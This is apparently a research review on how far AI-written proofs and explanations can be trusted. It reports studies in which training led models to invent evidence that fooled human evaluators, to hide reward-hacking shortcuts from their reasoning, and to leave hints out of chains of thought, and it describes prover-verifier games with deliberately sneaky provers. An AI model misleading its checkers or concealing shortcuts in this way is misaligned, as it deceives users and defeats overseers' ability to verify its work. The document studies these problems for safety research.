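By late 2026, AI systems were solving major open problems, but the best-known solutions rarely require anyone to trust a prose argument. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, and credited Claude Fable 5 with discovering it. Anyone can check an explicit counterexample by calculation. In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, all with formal proofs in Lean.

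Such announcements don't reveal an error rate. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, stress that developers announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows how many problems their models attempted. They gave five AIs the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the others solved none. The solutions had to be in Lean, so a failed attempt could not pass for a proof.

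*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its internal models to propose prose solutions to 21 open problems. The mathematicians who had posed the problems as a benchmark considered only 10 of the solutions genuine, and found the material poorly written and hard to understand. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 within days of a much larger release in October.

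Stronger models make fewer errors on problems of the same difficulty. On IMProofBench, the estimated share of complete solutions rose from 32% for GPT-5.2 to 49% for GPT-5.4. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in First Proof's third round than in its second, although *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two rounds because the problems and the scoring changed. This most likely means that convincing errors have become rarer on problems of a given difficulty but remain common on the hardest problems that models attempt, where fewer people can catch them.

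### Errors that graders miss

Graders can only count the errors they notice. If 30 of 100 proofs are wrong and graders catch 80% of those, they will report 24 wrong proofs and accept the other six. Measured error rates are therefore lower bounds, provided that graders seldom reject correct proofs. This assumption is reasonable for First Proof, because its referees explain their objections in reports that the organisers publish, so other mathematicians can check them.

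Experts' grades are not very consistent. When Schmitt and colleagues had several judges grade the same answers on a four-level scale, the judges gave identical scores in 56.2% of cases and scores within one point of each other in 89.6%. In the other 10.4%, they differed by at least two points, which is a large difference on that scale, though the scores alone don't show which judge was right.

Material that experts prepare carefully can also contain many mistakes. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a well-known test of advanced mathematics, though human reviewers had not yet confirmed them. Formalising the AI proofs that referees accepted would give a better idea of how many errors the referees missed.

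## Training experiments: models rewarded for human approval

The reader experiments used explanations from existing models, so they can't show how training on human approval changes a model's explanations. Testing that requires training a model on approval and comparing its answers before and after.

### Why approval can reward convincing mistakes

Developers train models on people's ratings mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate some of a model's answers. Because having people rate every answer would be too slow and expensive, developers train a separate reward model to predict the ratings. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

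Raters approve answers that look right. Most of these may be right, but some contain mistakes the raters missed. Training reinforces both equally, and on a hard question it may be easier to make a wrong answer convincing than to find the right one.

Suppose a model gets half of its questions right, and readers approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, or 60% overall. If the model starts adding invented statistics and readers then approve 65% of its wrong answers, overall approval rises to 72.5%, although no more answers are right. Without the statistics, the model would have to get 81% of its questions right to reach the same approval rate. The incentive to be right also shrinks, because a right answer is now only 15 percentage points more likely than a wrong one to be approved, down from 40.

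The invented statistics spread because answers that contain them score better, much as a trait spreads in a population under selection, so nobody has to intend it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that most discussion still relies on qualitative arguments.

Mathematicians whose diagrams misled readers had not been trained on those readers' approval. Kempe believed his proof, and nobody had picked his diagrams from thousands of alternatives because they hid the error best. Refereeing does favour convincing proofs to some extent, since a wrong proof is published only if it gets past the referee. But RLHF changes the model itself over many rounds, while a referee only judges a finished paper. Readers could mostly trust Euclid's diagrams, but this is therefore weak evidence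 that they could trust arguments from a model trained on their approval.

Training for human approval can exploit known weaknesses in raters. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tended to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, and that training on predicted preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful". But flattery is a different problem from a mistake hidden in an argument that the reader is checking for errors.

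### Testing approval against correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, carried out the first systematic test of whether ordinary approval training makes mistakes harder for people to catch. They distinguish three rewards:

- the oracle reward, which is whether the answer is actually correct
- the human reward, which is whether a person with limited time judges it correct
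- the training reward, an automatic imitation of human judgement that the model is trained on

Training raises the third of these directly. The experiment measured what happened to the other two.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

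Wen and colleagues tried two training rewards for the questions. The task-specific reward was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the general one on users' preferences between chatbot answers on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS, because a pilot study showed that evaluators relied on a few simple tests. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

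The models, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek Coder for the programs, each had about seven billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged outputs on 250 items per task from before and after training, without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

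Approval rose in all three versions of the experiment, but correctness barely changed. The false positive rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
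| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators put in as much effort after the model's training as before it. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Most evaluators made more errors after the training (between 71% and 90%, depending on the version), so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

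Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness directly and had people evaluate 160 of the same items. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than under the imitation rewards. So it was the reward, not the training method, that made wrong answers so convincing.

### How far an accepted answer can be trusted

An accepted answer is less likely to be right when the false positive rate is higher. If half of 1,000 answers are right, and readers accept 80% of the right ones both before and after training, they accept 400 right answers each time. At the false positive rate of 41.0% before training, they also accept 205 wrong ones, so about 66% of accepted answers are right. At the rate of 65.1% after training, they accept about 326 wrong ones, and that share falls to about 55%.

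The assumed 80% is probably too high for this experiment. If half of the answers were right, the reported error rates imply that evaluators accepted only about 55% of right answers before training and 48% afterwards. An accepted answer would then have been right about 57% of the time before training and 42% afterwards. This estimate is rough because the error rates and false positive rates cover different sets of questions, but it fits the evaluators' overall error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

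### What misled the evaluators

On the questions, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but what it invented before training was often irrelevant or nonsensical. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, and the model wrongly chose the answer that publishers would have more money. Before training, it argued vaguely that publishers could attract more authors. After training, it presented invented quotations with figures for what open access would add to the British, American and Australian economies. An evaluator agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but even real figures about national economies would not show that publishers gain.

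The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments became more consistent, whereas the original model sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other. Its errors about cause and effect went from obvious to subtle. Removing contradictions normally improves an argument, but here it took away the sign of a wrong answer that readers notice most easily. In Park and colleagues' study, people noticed contradictions far more often than missing steps.

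The programs misled people in almost the opposite way, because evaluators couldn't follow them. Incorrect programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on running tests. The programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, which the model had never seen. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

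Approval training favours whatever gets past the person checking, which was a fluent argument in one task and an illegible program in the other. The programs became more persuasive as they became less legible, so a developer who watched only for suspiciously polished prose would have missed them.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect bad code automatically from their model's internal activity, but the method did little better than guessing. In earlier research, a similar method had identified bad code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

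### Did the model have a chance to be right?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) inspected the code used by Wen and colleagues and disputed their description of the training as standard practice. During training on the questions, the model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and the answer was no in 86–88% of cases. The reward model received none of the passage.

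Under these conditions the model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it could reward only how good the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward, the resulting models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model no longer got worse as its reward increased. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result, which may also have depended on the older model or how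 it was prompted.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the flaws were part of the design, because real raters also judge with limited time and information. This is a fair defence of using a reward model that can't check the passage, but a weaker one of hiding the passage from the model that has to answer, which a developer would normally treat as a bug. The programming task had a milder version of the problem. Training truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code for reasons unrelated to the evaluators.

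The human results hold up despite this criticism. Evaluators had the full passage, and the trained model's wrong answers still fooled them more often. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part with their repaired model, so nobody knows whether its remaining mistakes also became more convincing. Training could leave readers better off on average even if it made each remaining mistake harder to catch. Suppose a model is right 72% of the time, and readers accept 80% of its right answers and wrong ones at the worse rate of 65.1%. Then 76% of the answers they accept would be right, compared with 66% in the earlier example before training.

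The experiment is best read as showing what approval training can do when the reward carries almost no information about correctness. That condition fits research proofs, which may take a specialist days to referee, better than school arithmetic, where raters can check the answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues measured the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF.

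The time limits matter for the same reason. Nobody can read several thousand words carefully in three minutes, and evaluators with an hour might have caught most of the invented quotations. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test more or less capable evaluators. Still, developers collect many ratings from people in a hurry, so short limits are realistic for training data even if a careful reader would be harder to fool.

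### When persuasion is the whole reward

More recent experiments have deliberately removed correctness from the reward. Cheng and You (2025) found in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive. That alone might be harmless, since a model could persuade by finding better evidence.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examined how models persuade. The experimenters rewarded two small Qwen3 models only for how far they shifted a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. On a set of test cases named after London's Old Bailey criminal court, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Fabrication also increased in conversations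 about house showings and nutrition.

After 100 steps, the measured rate of using false information was nearly 1.0 for models trained with a stubborn listener, compared with 0.73 for those trained with a neutral one. Sceptical raters push a model towards the truth only if they can tell true claims from false ones. If they are merely hard to persuade, they reward stronger claims, including invented ones.

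These rewards are more extreme than approval, because a rater asked whether an answer is correct will catch some errors. The results support the mechanism but don't show how strong it is in ordinary training. Fabrication increased here even though passages weren't shortened, so the shortening bug can't be the whole explanation for such behaviour.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In all these experiments, the reward applied to what the model told its audience. A reward can also apply to the chain of thought. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident, when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning.

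The shortcuts were reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might write one that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. If the model is penalised when its reasoning mentions this plan, it could avoid future penalties either by no longer taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

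In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often the reasoning used terms related to hacking, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

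If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% increase in suspicious features reflects an equal increase in shortcuts, it would take 1,260 by the end. Silent shortcuts would rise from 112 to about 459, and openly mentioned ones would fall from 888 to about 801. Although the total would have risen, someone who read the reasoning would conclude that the model was cheating slightly less, and someone who only counted suspicious words would conclude that it was cheating less than half as much.

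This is more direct evidence about faithfulness than the persuasion experiments, because it concerns what the reasoning leaves out about how the model got its answer. The silent share is the fraction of shortcuts that go unmentioned, so it can't rise just because a model takes more of them. In a similar run by Google where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the silence.

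A proof checker can't catch such omissions, and readers had less to work with than Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who could at least compare an invented quotation with the passage. To find a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention, somebody has to examine the solution itself or change something in the question and see whether the answer changes too. Tests of whether a model's reasoning mentions what caused its answer use the second method.

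The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, plus one comparison. The penalty also applied to the admissions that made the reasoning useful. Rewarding a model for clear sentences or a tidy layout would put less pressure on it to hide anything. Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check, as prover-verifier training does, might make some errors easier to see. The incident shows that pressure on visible reasoning can reduce faithfulness, but other ways of making reasoning readable may not.

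Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Other developers could also leave the reasoning unpenalised and still train the final answer to suit its readers. That would protect the chain of thought from this kind of pressure, but it would not protect final answers, which is where the explanations that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators appeared.

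## Training experiments: models rewarded for being easy to check

In approval training, the model changes to suit its checker, but nobody corrects the checker's mistakes. A prover-verifier game also rewards a model for convincing a checker, but it gives a separate reward for fooling the checker with wrong answers and then retrains the checker on those attempts. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed these games in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They borrowed the roles of a powerful, untrusted prover and a weak, trusted verifier from complexity theory, and found that only some versions of the game lead to reliable checking, even in theory. Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models that solve grade-school maths problems.

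### How the game works

Kirchner and colleagues used two models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to have the right answer. In the main experiment, the prover was trained with about 1,000 times as much compute as the verifier.

The prover plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role, it should solve the problem correctly and explain each step. In the sneaky role, it should introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out.

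Training runs in rounds:

1. The verifier sees right and wrong solutions to the same problems and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover writes solutions in both roles. Reinforcement learning rewards helpful solutions that are right and convince the verifier, and sneaky solutions that are wrong and convince it.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training material, and the next round begins.

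Both models start each round from their original weights, so only the verifier's training data changes. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round should fail in the next, because the verifier will have trained on examples of it.

The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Here are the rewards for four invented solutions:

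| Answer | Score compared with average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| wrong | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| right | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| wrong | −0.9 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a right answer with an unconvincing solution gets a lower reward (−1) than a wrong answer with a convincing one (−0.6). A reward that put correctness first worked worse. Under that reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors.

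A program labels each solution "right" or "wrong" by comparing only its final answer with the known one. The verifier therefore learns to accept a solution with a gap if its final answer is right.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Write h for the helpful prover and v(x, z) for the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for solution z to problem x. Let c(x, z) be 1 if z has the right final answer and 0 if it doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover checkable if two conditions hold:

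- **Completeness:** c(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every problem x.
- **Soundness:** for every prover s of the same kind as h and every problem x, if c(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

In words, the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions, but no prover can get a wrong answer accepted.

By Theorem 1, a verifier and a helpful prover meet both conditions exactly when they are part of a stable outcome of the game, called a "Stackelberg equilibrium". The verifier first commits to a way of scoring, knowing that the prover will respond in whatever way earns the most reward in each role. The outcome is stable if no player could then do better by changing.

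In a stable outcome, the verifier correctly scores every solution it receives, so the sneaky prover's wrong solutions get zero. If any other wrong solution would score above zero, the sneaky prover could get a higher reward by switching to it, and the outcome would not be stable. The verifier is therefore sound, because every wrong solution must score zero, including those nobody has written yet.

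The proof needs strong assumptions. The prover must be able to produce any solution to any problem, since otherwise the sneaky prover might be unable to switch. Every problem must have at least one right and one wrong solution. Every solution that suits the prover's role must earn more than every solution that doesn't, but the reward in the table breaks this condition. The proof also assumes that the verifier can score everything correctly, while the experiment is interesting because the verifier is weak.

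Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real language models don't meet the theorem's assumptions and that training may not reach a stable outcome. The theorem describes the result of successful training, but only experiments can show how close actual training gets to that result.

### What happened to the solutions

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained the prover only to get right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways. By late in training, they were largely unintelligible.

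Seventy-five people then made 15,983 judgements about whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones. So a model's solutions can become harder to check even if nobody rewards it for misleading people.

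After the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had judged the original model's, and the prover got more problems right. However, it gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone, a legibility tax of about 20 percentage points.

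That estimate may be too high. The model used the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, so training for clear explanations may also have restricted its reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues add that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

The human results also have limits. Kirchner and colleagues report only the share of judgements that were correct, which does not separate wrong solutions that people accepted from right ones they rejected. They also tested only grade-school maths, where a patient reader could check every line.

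### Subtler errors from the sneaky prover

The sneaky prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. In one solution, it added 45 and 90 to get 110, then subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. Later solutions were mostly sound, with a single error in the middle.

In one example from round 3, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. Each gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the areas correctly and is right to divide 1,150 by 400, but it gives the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The flatmates therefore appear to need four gallons instead of three, and each one's share comes to $100 instead of $75. Every later step follows from the wrong result, so a reader who checks only whether the solution is coherent will accept it.

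When GPT-4 rated small portions of the wrong solutions, the average rating rose from round to round, but the worst portion of each solution still scored very low. The errors had become fewer and more localised, but a stronger model could still find them.

It is less clear whether people found these errors harder to spot. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but this comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Only ten people took part, and they had a minute for each solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused the fall, or practice could have hidden a larger one. The study with 75 people included no sneaky solutions.

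### How weak the verifier should be

The game worked best when the verifier was much weaker than the prover, but not too weak. Results were similar for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute.

When the verifier was a tenth the size of the smallest of these, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. For example, when asked how old someone's father was, the prover introduced "useful concepts" and "useful notations" at length and gave the age in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high, but the solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool.

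Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check solutions at all, and that a prover the same size as the verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. They also say they may have chosen poor training settings for models of these sizes.

Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked the trained verifiers with new provers that had only the sneaky role. After the first round, none of the three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Two of the three kept succeeding until round 4 against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

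This matters when small models stand in for people. If the best verifier has a particular strength relative to the prover, a developer would need to know how much weaker than the prover a human reader is, and that gap will change as models improve.

### A second model to write up the answer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might disappear if one model found the answer and another turned its rough work into a readable solution. Kim and Lee tested this with small open models. They trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the translator, then used the problem and the solver's work to write a new solution.

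The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. Kim and Lee prove a theorem like Theorem 1 for this game, except that the solver is allowed to be wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
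| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax vanishes almost by design, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time and so had to be about as accurate. The ordinary game's score of 22.3% may also make the benefit look larger than it is. Kim and Lee note that the prover in that game had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could explain part of the loss.

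It is unclear whether the translations are easier to check, and Kim and Lee's own example gives some reason to doubt it. They had no people evaluate the translations, and say only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured.

One problem asks how many books a library lends in total if it lends 42 one day and three times as many the next. The trained solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, then adds 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator states the 42, works out the 126, and writes "Answer: 168", omitting the addition even though the prompt asked for every step. The sneaky translator takes the same two steps but writes "Answer: 126 books".

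Readers can easily supply the missing addition, but it is the only step that distinguishes the right solution from the wrong one. A verifier that accepts one and rejects the other must do the sum itself or rely on something other than the reasoning. The rewards don't discourage leaving the step out, because they depend on the final answer and the verifier's score. This example shows that a shorter and tidier proof can be less complete, but not how often this happens.

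Kim and Lee point out that when the solver is wrong, the faithful translator in their theorem has the same task as the sneaky one, because both must write an argument for a wrong answer. In training, they changed the reward to penalise convincing proofs of wrong answers. But an unconvincing proof loses a flat 2 points, and with their groups of four solutions, the penalty for a convincing proof of a wrong answer is always less than 2 points, so the translator still scores higher by being convincing.

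### What the rewritten proof says about the solver

Kim and Lee use "faithful" much more narrowly than usual, to mean only that the translator and the solver give the same final answer. Suppose the pupil who copied 408 from a neighbour gives the answer to a friend, who writes out 17 × 24 correctly. The friend's working would count as perfectly faithful, even though it doesn't show that the pupil copied the answer.

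The translator sees the solver's written work and is prompted to use the same reasoning, but the training doesn't check that it does. If the solver wrote that it had used a hint, the translator could leave this out and write a plausible derivation instead, which would probably have a better chance of convincing the verifier.

Even a translator that tried to preserve the important steps might not recognise them. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model 50 times from each point in its chain of thought to measure how much each step changed its chance of reaching its eventual answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wondered whether it had made an error. The first doubt changed nothing, but the second exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

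The two sentences look almost equally important on the page. Language models asked to pick out the steps that mattered did better than a simple baseline, but scored far below the best result the measurements allowed. Training a model for the task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. An ordinary write-up would leave out both doubts, even though one of them led to the answer.

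The translation can still be useful. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explaining how a model reasoned, and a reader who only needs to know whether 168 is right can check a good translation without knowing where it came from. A translator also leaves the solver's chain of thought unchanged, so a developer could keep both texts and use each for a different purpose.

### Reasoning that other models can continue

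*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* replaces the sceptical verifier with cooperative models. Its method, REMUL, trains a "speaker" model to write reasoning that other models can continue. REMUL cuts off the speaker's reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and gives each partial version to three "listener" models, which finish the reasoning and answer. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the speaker's own answer, even if that answer is wrong, for a maximum of nine points per problem.

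Used alone, this reward made the speaker less accurate. When a reward for correct answers was added, the two interfered with each other. REMUL therefore trains for correctness separately, by showing the model correct answers without adjusting how it writes its reasoning.

The experimenters tested faithfulness partly by adding a hint to the question. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its explanation mentioned the hint. The figures below are averages for one model, Qwen3-14B, over four sets of reasoning problems.

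| Training | Accuracy | Explanations that mention the hint | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 93.2 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 94.7 |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 91.1 |
| Both rewards at once | 49.8% | 63.7% | 93.2 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 94.1 |

The listener reward raised both readability and faithfulness, the correctness reward lowered both, and REMUL improved all three columns over the original model. These results count against a simple trade-off between readability and faithfulness.

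When the experimenters interrupted the reasoning of a speaker trained only on the listener reward, it generally needed more of its reasoning to answer correctly than it had before that training. So the main explanation probably isn't that the speaker learned to announce its answer early for the listeners to copy.

The changes in legibility are small, though, and the scores came from a language model, GPT-OSS 20B, not from people. The training also doesn't test for errors, so a speaker gets the full reward even if its mistake leads all three listeners to the same wrong answer.

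*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) has a similar aim. It trains a model to write solutions jointly with a frozen, weaker partner, and the two swap at random as the solution is written. The stronger model is rewarded only if the joint solution is right, so training favours writing that the partner can build on. In one experiment with school maths, the stronger model's use of a notation that the partner didn't use fell from 99% to 0% within 20 training updates, while its accuracy stayed above the partner's.

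In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a newer model and competition maths. The tandem model did as well alone as one trained in the ordinary way, so there was no visible legibility tax. When each model took turns with the weaker partner, the tandem model kept 99.8% of its solo score and the ordinary one kept 94.3%. Jiao and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the partner understood the reasoning, since it may have corrected errors or solved part of the problem itself.

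Reasoning that a weaker model can continue may still be easier to check. Roytburg and colleagues found that, in maths and logic, chains of reasoning that helped weaker models reach the answer also tended to be easier for weak models to verify. The link was weaker for questions that depended on facts. But the models that produced those chains had not been trained to fool a checker, and the link might not hold after such training.

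### Whether the checker learns from its mistakes

Without an adversary in training, a model can learn to exploit a checker's mistakes, and those mistakes can remain uncorrected. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a setting where the true score could be computed exactly. Small models explained why an automatic gate had allowed or blocked a request, and a program identified which facts about the request had determined the decision.

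One flawed checker tested only whether the facts in an explanation were enough to settle the decision. If three facts are relevant and an explanation cites those three along with five irrelevant ones, this checker gives it a score of 1 out of 1. The exact checker also measures the share of cited facts that are relevant (3/8) and gives the explanation about 0.55.

Training against the flawed checker raised that checker's score to 0.940 but lowered the true score from 0.731 to 0.667, because the models padded their explanations with irrelevant facts. Training against the exact checker raised the true score to 0.871. Training against the flawed checker did harm in all ten repetitions, though the amount varied widely and in three of them could have been due to chance. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also reports that the checker's reward rose as correctness fell, in another language model.

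Kirchner and colleagues saw a more extreme version when they removed the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. The prover's accuracy fell below 20% in early rounds. Retraining the verifier on the resulting errors made it harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. The result for people comes from the same flawed pilot study, so it is weak evidence that the sneaky role is necessary.

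No experiment has isolated the effect of an adversary. Kirchner and colleagues' main experiment used different tasks and models from Wen and colleagues', and it rewarded correct answers, which Wen and colleagues' approval training did not. Even so, the results are most consistent with the outcome depending on whether training includes an adversary that tries to fool the checker and whether the checker learns from those attempts. Approval training also finds the checker's weak points, but it rewards the model for exploiting them. In the prover-verifier game, someone who knows the right answers labels successful deceptions as errors, and the next verifier learns to reject them. Cooperative methods such as REMUL can make reasoning easier to follow without an adversary, but they don't provide this protection against convincing mistakes.

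If the labels cover only final answers, the verifier can learn to reject wrong answers but not to catch gaps in solutions that reach the right one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a checker on individual steps instead. A second model is rewarded for writing faulty steps that the checker accepts, and the checker is rewarded for classifying steps correctly. A program decides which steps are faulty by comparing their numbers, nouns and order of operations, among other things, with those of a reference solution. This may work for school arithmetic, but a research proof often has no reference solution, and the program could mark a valid step as an error because it takes a different route.

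For full proofs, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained against a learned verifier that looks for flaws. When asked to write a proof and then assess it, the model tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier did not. The developers therefore also rewarded it for assessing its own proofs accurately, so that admitting a gap could score higher than hiding it, provided the verifier detected the gap.

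## Measurements of faithfulness: explanations compared with what the model did

A grader can compare a model's answer with the correct one, but has no reference for how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) notes that a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, and that its developers don't understand most of what it does. Researchers therefore mostly test faithfulness from the outside, by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it, or by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. For a few simple tasks, they have also traced part of the computation inside the network.

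### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

One kind of hint test starts with a question the model answers correctly, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should say so. The score is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If the model switches on 40 of 200 questions and its reasoning acknowledges the hint on 10 of those, the score is 10 out of 40, or 25%, with the other 160 questions excluded.

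With multiple-choice questions, an unsure model may pick the hinted answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, reduces this problem by using open-ended questions.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues changed models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their chains of thought. In 2025 Anthropic's study "Reasoning models don't always say what they think" tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the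 omissions.

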